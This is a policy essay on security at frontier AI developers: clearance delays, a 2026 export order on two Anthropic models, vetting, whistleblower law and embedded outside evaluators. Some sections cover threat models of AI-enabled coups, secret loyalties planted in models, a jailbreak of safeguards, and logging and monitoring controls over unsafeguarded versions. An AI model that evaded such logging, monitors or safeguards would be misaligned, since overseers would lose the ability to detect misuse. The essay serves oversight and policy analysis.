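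### Eight months for a clearance

If AI researchers needed government clearances, they would join a long queue. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background investigations, reported that new Top Secret cases took an average of 249 days from start to finish in the last quarter of fiscal year 2024, and Secret cases took 138. A long-standing federal target for Top Secret cases was 114 days. The agency had about 290,000 pending cases, and by mid-2025 it had cut that number by about a quarter.

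These averages cover only the fastest 90% of cases. Investigators usually need longer for people who have lived abroad or have close relatives there, so many AI researchers would probably fall into the slowest 10%. Researchers who aren't American citizens normally can't hold a clearance at all.

The backlog reached about 725,000 cases in 2018, fell to around 200,000 within two years and then grew again. A law that sent several thousand AI staff to the same investigators at once would add little to the total, but those staff would wait behind everyone already in the queue unless the government gave them priority.

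An eight-month wait for a clearance matters more in AI than in most other work that requires one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better methods halve the computing power a language model needs for a given performance about every eight months, so a new recruit would wait through one whole halving. A recruit who stayed at the company for three years in total would spend 22% of that time waiting.

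The fee for an investigation is only a few thousand dollars, but the wait is much more expensive. A researcher who earns $500,000 a year costs her employer about $333,000 in salary over eight months. Most of that isn't wasted if she can do other useful work in the meantime, so the cost depends on how much of the company's work needs clearance. A developer that requires clearance only for 60 custodians of the weights can find them other tasks while they wait, but it can't do that for its researchers if the whole research programme requires clearance.

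### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular leading model. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 was for a smaller group and was the same underlying model with certain safeguards removed.

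Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for all customers. Its foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days.

The order was not a response to anything the employees had done. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model after US government bans foreign nationals use* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic believed the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, previously known software flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

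This is close to a natural experiment on the value of access. The order let Anthropic's American staff keep using the models but barred foreign colleagues on the same teams. The company could compare what each group produced before, during and after those 18 days. It would have to allow for Americans running queries for their colleagues, which would make the loss look smaller. No such comparison appears to be public, and without one the episode is weak evidence of how much research the order delayed.

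A comparison would also underestimate the effect of a permanent ban. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were still available, and staff could postpone the work that most needed the new ones. Hardly anyone changes career over an interruption of less than three weeks, but an employee who expected never to use her company's best model again would have good reason to look for another job.

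The order covered one company and lasted 18 days. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, expected that applying the same rule to every developer would make leading models unprofitable to build, and perhaps illegal, because so many foreigners work on them. That may well be right for a lasting rule without licences, but officials might have granted licences to many of the staff if the order had continued.

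The clearest losses were outside the company. Organisations that had built the models into their own software lost the service without notice, as did people using Mythos 5 to find and repair security flaws. The government seems to have recognised this. Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 June it restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, four days before it lifted the order altogether.

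A developer can reduce the damage from any future order if it already knows which of its staff count as foreign persons and can remove one person's access to one model. This wouldn't have helped Anthropic's customers, but it would let employees who are still allowed to work continue.

### The people a ban would exclude

Some people think a ban on foreign staff would be worth the disruption. Just Security reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American developers from the developers' leading models, but dropped the idea after companies objected. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, who defended the June order by writing that some things are "more important than revenue cycles". Amy Kremer, who leads the campaign group Humans First,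 has warned that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information, Mint reports.

The best argument for a ban is that a government can pressure even loyal employees. It can threaten parents who live under its control, and Chinese law requires citizens to support intelligence work. An honest person may give in to such a threat, and no character check would predict it.

One argument against a ban is the number of people it would affect. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A ban would remove a smaller share, because the estimate includes people who have become American citizens and Americans who studied abroad, and export law treats permanent residents like citizens.

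Just Security puts China's share of researchers at leading AI conferences at 38%, based on a tracker by MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute. In the tracker, however, 38% is the share of researchers at American institutions who took their first degree in China, while 37% took theirs in the US. The tracker covers researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of all those researchers, 47% had first degrees from China in 2022, up from 29% in 2019. None of these figures is for the staff of a particular developer, and companies don't publish their own.

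Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff, of whom 1,000 are citizens of countries that the government distrusts. Suppose also that 5 in 1,000 of this group are hostile, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the others. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Excluding the group would remove five of the seven hostile employees, along with 995 loyal ones. On average, two hostile people would remain among the other 2,000, with about an 86% chance of at least one. Even on assumptions that favour a ban, the company would lose a third of its staff and still need nearly all its other controls.

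Loyal people who lose their jobs would also take their knowledge with them. Just Security points out that China recruits through programmes such as Qiming, and has approached leading researchers with no ties to the country. It is uncertain whether many would go. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. This suggests most want to stay when they can, but it doesn't show what they would do if a ban kept them from the best models.

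Britain's wartime experience offers evidence both for and against strict security rules. In 1940 such rules barred Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees from the Nazis, from secret work on radar. They worked on uranium instead, and calculated that a bomb would need far less of it than most physicists had thought. Their memorandum started the British bomb project. A year later Peierls recruited another refugee, Klaus Fuchs, who passed secrets from the project to the Soviet Union.

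### Judging contacts instead of passports

Just Security proposes a middle course of screening employees by their contacts and conduct, with stricter checks for more sensitive access. This would sacrifice much less speed and talent than a ban, because most employees would face only a quick check. For the most sensitive jobs, Just Security suggests adapting the government's security clearance guidelines, which consider foreign influence, divided loyalties and money trouble.

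In the example of 3,000 staff, the 1,000 foreign citizens could keep their jobs. The company would investigate only those who needed the most sensitive access, and it would ask the same questions of Americans who needed it. If 60 people needed that access and each investigation took a full week of work, one investigator could finish them all in a little over a year.

The existing rules for military technology treat regular travel to certain countries, and continuing contact with people there, as possible warning signs. A researcher who phones her mother in Shanghai every Sunday and flies home for the new year shows both signs. A company that counts these against her will flag nearly every recent immigrant from China, in effect bringing back a nationality test. It should give more weight to contact with officials, secret payments, second employers and anything she failed to report. If she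 has a relative under a hostile government's control, the company should ask whether anyone has put pressure on her and make it easy for her to report any pressure later.

Some work would need an export licence however thorough the vetting. Just Security recommends that the government publish clear rules in advance, so that developers don't have to infer them from orders to individual companies. That would cost the government little, and researchers would know which rules applied to them before they moved to America for a job.

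### When delay is useful

All these estimates count delay as a drawback. But in 2026 some of the people building AI said that development was moving too fast. Albergotti noted that Anthropic had itself called for a pause in a blog post shortly before the government imposed one on the company. In September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic called for regulation and rigorous testing, according to Mint. If they are right about the danger, the delay a control causes may be one reason to have it.

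The effect of a delay depends on whose work it slows. A queue for clearances delays researchers who look for signs of deception in a model as well as engineers who make the model more capable. It may delay safety researchers more if their work depends more on academics, foreign visitors and short-term staff. Casadevall and Relman, two microbiologists whom Morse discusses, similarly worried that the pathogen laws could slow research on vaccines and treatments, leaving the public more vulnerable to the attacks the laws were meant to prevent.

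The value of a delay also depends on what people do with the time. During the 24 hours in which Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, testers ran about a dozen checks on it. Waiting for an investigator to process a job applicant's forms teaches nobody anything about a model. A government or company that wants slower development would do better to require more testing before each step than to count slow vetting as a safety measure.

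Security can still support a deliberate slowdown. If a developer holds back a dangerous model for six months but a spy copies it in the first week, the thief doesn't have to wait. Rivals are also more likely to agree to wait if they believe nobody can steal the results in the meantime. The best controls for this purpose, such as limits on how fast data can leave the building, stop copying without slowing down the people who test the model.

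### What competition does to the price

Most companies can't set their pace freely because they have to keep up with rivals. NDTV reports that extra security could slow development and complicate the share offerings that OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. When OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security in August, it lost them for other work, and its competitors did not have to do the same.

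Suppose stealing a model would cause $10 billion of harm, $1 billion of it to the developer. A control that cuts the annual chance of theft from 10% to 5% would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, but would save the developer only $50 million. If the control costs the developer $200 million a year through delay, a company that considers only its own interests will refuse it.

Suppose $160 million of that cost is business lost to faster rivals. If every developer has to adopt the control, they all slow down together and those customers have no faster developer to switch to. The cost falls to $40 million, less than the $50 million the developer saves, so even a selfish company would accept it. The $160 million was never much of a cost to society, since the rivals gained most of what the developer lost. A company may therefore estimate its security costs honestly and still produce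 a figure far too high to guide public policy.

The same reasoning applies to staff. NDTV reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, both to attract employees and because open discussion leads to new ideas. The first developer to divide its research into compartments and question all staff about their debts will lose some of them to its competitors. If all the leading developers do this, researchers who dislike the questions will have fewer alternatives, though they could still join a university, a small start-up or a company abroad.

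Foreign competition is the main weakness in this argument. An American rule doesn't slow a Chinese developer, so some of the lost business and staff would go there. The amount depends on how far behind that developer is and whether customers and recruits see it as a real alternative. It also depends on theft, which is the fastest way for a lagging rival to catch up.

Competition encourages some security measures. A developer has a strong reason to stop a departing engineer from taking a training method to a competitor, and would probably pay for that protection without any law. It has less reason to pay for protection against an intelligence service that would use a stolen model in secret and never compete for customers, even though that theft could do the public more harm. A rule common to all developers is therefore most useful for controls aimed at states, such as thorough vetting of the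 few people who handle the weights.

Rules that apply to every developer can also hurt some more than others. In Gross's study, small firms suffered most from wartime secrecy, and he suggests that some large firms may have gained because secrecy held back their rivals. A company with 5,000 staff can afford a vetting department and shielded rooms much more easily than one with 50. Making the rules stricter for more dangerous models would spare most small companies, since few can afford to train the most powerful models.

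## Secrecy, outside scrutiny and control by a few

Controls that slow a developer down are mostly a problem for the developer and its customers, but controls that hide its work matter to everyone else too, because outsiders can't object to what they don't know about.

When fewer people can open files or attend meetings about a powerful system, fewer can sell, leak or accidentally reveal what they learn, and rivals have to work out the methods for themselves. But there are also fewer people who might notice a mistake and complain. OpenAI's directors heard about Microsoft's test in India from an employee who stopped one of them in a corridor. Fewer employees would have known about the test in a company that restricted information more tightly.

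### Openness about what

In 2017 the leading AI developers still published much of their research. That year Bostrom asked whether this was good for the world in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He pointed out that they could be much more open, for example by putting webcams and microphones in the laboratory so that outsiders could listen to management meetings.

He thought sharing methods would probably do more good than harm in the short term, but worried about the period when developers get close to superhuman AI. A developer that is six months ahead can spend three months on safety tests and still finish first. If it publishes its methods and its lead shrinks to one month, a less careful rival may overtake it during the tests. But openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI.

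Bostrom called his analysis preliminary and reached no overall verdict. Most usefully, he separated several kinds of openness. He argued that publishing source code and scientific results may make the race between developers closer, while openness about safety measures and goals is probably good on balance. He also wanted outsiders to have enough access to help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans. By that standard, a developer could keep its training methods secret but publish how many people can use a version of the model without safeguards, since that number wouldn't help a rival build a better model.

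### What a few people could do with sole access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers the worst case for a closed project, in which a small group or even one person uses AI to seize control of a country. Even dictators have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal ones. If AI systems loyal only to a leader could do these people's work, that check would disappear.

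An executive or head of state with sole access to a model far better than anyone else's could use it to hack military systems, design weapons or plan a political campaign, so they might not need to replace the army before taking control.

Davidson and his co-authors expect fewer companies, and fewer people within them, to have access to powerful AI. Rising costs could drive out competitors, and AI that speeds up its own development could turn a short lead into a very large one. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research.

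Within a company, managers are likely to restrict the most dangerous abilities to a few staff, for good reasons. Once AI does the research, the human researchers may lose their access too. Executives could ask for unmonitored use, arguing that it would make them more productive or reduce the company's legal liability, and their employees would find it hard to refuse.

This argument rests on reasoning and assumes models far more capable than those of 2025. Like Yudkowsky's argument about leaks, it is strongest if the secret model is well ahead of everyone else's. Several companies with similar models could keep one another in check, though Forethought thinks a serious risk would remain. Part of what the argument describes is already happening, since developers keep some of their strongest models for internal use and rarely vet the people at the top.

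Forethought proposes different access rules for different abilities:

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | First the people who defend critical systems, while several parties monitor its use |
| AI research | Employees and auditors, so that nobody can plant a secret loyalty too sophisticated for the others to detect |
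| Strategy | The public where possible, or else staff, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

Company staff could use versions of a model without safeguards only through an interface that logs and monitors requests, or with permission from several people. Different teams would control different stages of development. Immediately after training, the company would record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and store copies of that code in several places. A test team would then try to obtain a version without safeguards and to plant a secret loyalty in the model.

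These rules would have to bind even the most senior executives. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the rules while seizing power, but hopes that fewer leaders will try if they never see a clear opportunity.

### Protection from spies and from the boss

Limiting access protects against spies but makes abuse by leaders easier to hide. Suppose again that 1 person in 1,000 is hostile. Suppose also that a chief executive misuses the model, and each person with access independently has a 2% chance of noticing and reporting the misuse. Both figures are invented.

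| People with access | Chance that at least one is hostile | Chance that at least one reports the misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 6% | 70% |
| 150 | 14% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Almost 100% |

A group of five is very safe from spies but offers hardly any protection against abuse by the chief executive. In practice it probably offers even less, because the chief executive can choose five people who owe him their careers.

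If better legal protection raised each person's chance of reporting misuse from 2% to 5%, there would be a 95% chance that at least one person in a group of 60 would report it. Adding 90 people instead would have the same benefit but would increase the risk of spies.

Logging lets people notice misuse without giving them the access they would need to commit it. A company could let 60 people use a version of a model without safeguards and have another 100 review records of what they did. The reviewers wouldn't need access to the weights, and software could remove dangerous details from the records before the reviewers saw them. An executive might order staff to delete the logs, so someone the executive can't dismiss should hold a copy.

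The two-person rule has a similar weakness if both people work for the same boss. It can stop an engineer who acts alone, but a chief executive may be able to order both people to approve his request. For the most dangerous versions of a system, the second approval should come from someone he doesn't control, such as a board committee member or an outside evaluator.

Giving several independent organisations access changes the calculation most. Five organisations with 12 people each still have 60 people in total, so the simple estimate of the risk from spies stays at 6%, but the head of one organisation can't silence the 48 people in the other four. All five should use the model on the developer's machines, because if each had its own copy of the weights, a thief could attack whichever had the weakest security.

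*AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes a more modest form of sharing, in which a developer would give cleared staff and relevant government agencies a document describing a powerful model's abilities, test results and safeguards before using it internally. More people could then judge the risk without being able to run the model. Forethought also proposes informing legislators from all major parties, so that a president couldn't control everyone who receives the information.

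### Oppenheimer's clearance

Vetting can also silence people who might object. In 1949 Robert Oppenheimer chaired a committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead, and Oppenheimer made powerful enemies. In December 1953 the commission suspended his security clearance.

The charges against Oppenheimer cited his ties to communist friends and relatives before the war and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. His lawyers had no clearance and could not see some of the evidence. The FBI had tapped his telephone and passed information about his talks with his lawyers to the Atomic Energy Commission. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because it considered his conduct over the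 hydrogen bomb "disturbing".

The commission upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June 1954, the day before his consulting contract was due to end. The majority relied on his character and associations rather than his views on the bomb. Their concern had some basis, because in 1943 he had lied to security officers about a friend's approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But officials had known the main facts for years, and the commission had kept his clearance after reviewing his file in 1947. The biggest change since then was in his standing in Washington.

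In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the process had been unfair and had broken the commission's own rules.

This case shows that an employer can use true facts about someone's past to punish them for a current disagreement, though one case can't show how often this happens. Vague standards make it easier. Under the Department of Energy's current programme, for instance, hostility towards authority can count against a person. A researcher who objects to a test could lose access to the model while her company investigates her, and without access she couldn't show that she is right. Her company should keep anyone she has criticised out of the decision, give her written reasons and let her appeal quickly to someone independent.

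Similar questions arose when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, about a year after he shared a memo on weak security with board members. He says OpenAI accused him of leaking because he had sent a planning document to outside researchers for comment. He also says the company told him the memo was a major reason it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against someone who has embarrassed it.

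### The law for staff who speak out

California's SB 53 protects some employees of leading AI developers from retaliation when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

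The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. No contract may prevent a report that the act protects. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

The main gap in these protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Suppose an engineer at Heron who isn't on the safety staff finds out that an executive is using the unsafeguarded version with logging switched off. This part of SB 53 probably doesn't protect her. An older California law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, which might help if the developer's published framework promised to log such use. A contractor who noticed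 the same thing would be in a weaker position.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced in May 2025, would close much of this gap. It would cover contractors as well as current and former employees, and protect reports about both security weaknesses and dangers to the public. A person who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, and couldn't sign these rights away.

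But when no law has been broken, the bill would also require a "substantial and specific" danger. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests relaxing this standard to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. That is a fairer test for an employee who sees only a small part of the evidence.

Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade someone with shares worth millions to report wrongdoing. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points to the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme in California would achieve little at present, because SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation. The largest reward for a single violation would be $300,000, less than many AI researchers earn in a year.

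Scher also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that their organisation is doing no forbidden research. He designed this to verify an international halt to AI development, but a company could use it to confirm that nobody has used an unsafeguarded version without logging. A chief executive who wanted to hide such use would have to persuade several people to sign a false statement, and any of them might refuse.

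### Outsiders with company laptops

Employees who speak out still depend on the company for their pay and access. Outside evaluators need not depend on it, but until recently most of them tested only a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Late tests also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. Apollo had a stake in this argument because it was becoming an embedded evaluator, but the attack is still a good example of what late testing misses.

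In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this access. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models.

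OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Its terms come from Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, an article in his AI newsletter that quotes the company and its evaluators at length. These are some of the arrangements at both companies:

| Evaluator | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Findings without approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
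| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in a risk report | A review, with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

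METR will also work at OpenAI, where it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR will choose its own priorities within the agreed access. The fourth organisation is Transluce, another AI research non-profit.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but doesn't think the agreements fulfil Altman's pledge, because each team gets only the access its study needs. That seems right, since an evaluator with a list of permitted files, unlike one with an employee's access, has to ask before looking in another part of the company to follow up a surprising finding.

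### Who checks the evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a company are insiders too. The terms Reuters reported for METR's staff did not include background checks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for expertise and independence, and says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. These conditions protect the public from biased reviews without protecting the company from an evaluator who is a spy.

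The company should give outside evaluators the same checks as employees with similar access. Even without special vetting, they would add little risk. At the assumed rate of 1 hostile insider per 1,000 people, adding six evaluators to a group of 60 raises the chance of having at least one from 5.8% to 6.4%. That increase is worth accepting because the evaluators would be the only people there who don't work for the chief executive.

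Evaluators' independence is harder to secure. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it. Accenture may do careful work, but it has more to lose from a damaging report than a non-profit would.

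METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. However, it accepts free access to the companies' models and uses it in its own research. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire rejected the idea. This suggests some independence, but he thinks its current role looks much like contract work.

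Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, as Brookhaven's director chose the reviewers of its collider. They can also decline to renew an agreement.

### What evaluators may tell the public

METR's first results from Anthropic show what a secretive developer will let an outsider report. For about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The project predated the September pledge and was separate from it, but it raised the same questions about publication.

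METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in mid-July was low. Unlike the company, though, METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also found that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated how fast development was accelerating.

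Readers can't check these conclusions properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

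McCandlish's reason is serious and close to Bostrom's worry about races. It also shows a limit to Bostrom's distinction, because evidence that a developer is speeding up may also reveal how. Anthropic gains commercially from the same redactions, so outsiders need a way to tell which reason applies. Forethought suggests giving auditors enough access to judge whether redactions are appropriate. A second evaluator could read the full report and state publicly whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions. This would add a few insiders but give the public two independent opinions.

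Even with the redactions, the arrangement led to the first disclosure in which an outside group with access to internal data told the public that a developer's own report was too reassuring, and the developer couldn't stop it.

A different restriction in OpenAI's terms bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that a manager skipped a safety check, and no record of it survives, OpenAI can keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may reveal that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from unfounded gossip, but it can also block staff accounts when logs are missing, which is when Apollo needs those accounts most.

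### Government testers, academics and resident inspectors

Governments also get early access to models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let an American government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test new models before and after release. The center and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint evaluation of an Anthropic model that November. Staff at both institutes go through government vetting, which in Britain starts with checks of identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record. Government testers can also see secret intelligence about threats, but they may have to keep their most worrying results from the public.

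Most academic researchers have much less access. Developers give some of them free use of released models, normally with no vetting beyond an application, but researchers learn nothing about internal models this way. They can also lose this access. In March 2024, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking developers not to sue people who test models for flaws in good faith or suspend their accounts. An academic who wants to study an unreleased model usually has to join a developer or work with one, and accept its rules on publication.

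Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring every leading developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they had enough money and access. Companies could then no longer drop outside review altogether, but apparently they could still choose their reviewers.

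Nuclear power offers a stronger precedent. As Scher notes, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The plant's owner can't choose or dismiss them, and they see daily operations rather than a prepared demonstration. An inspector at an AI developer could hold the second copy of the logs and hear privately from staff. But a government inspector answers to the government, which may want the model for itself, so the developer would still need evaluators from outside government.
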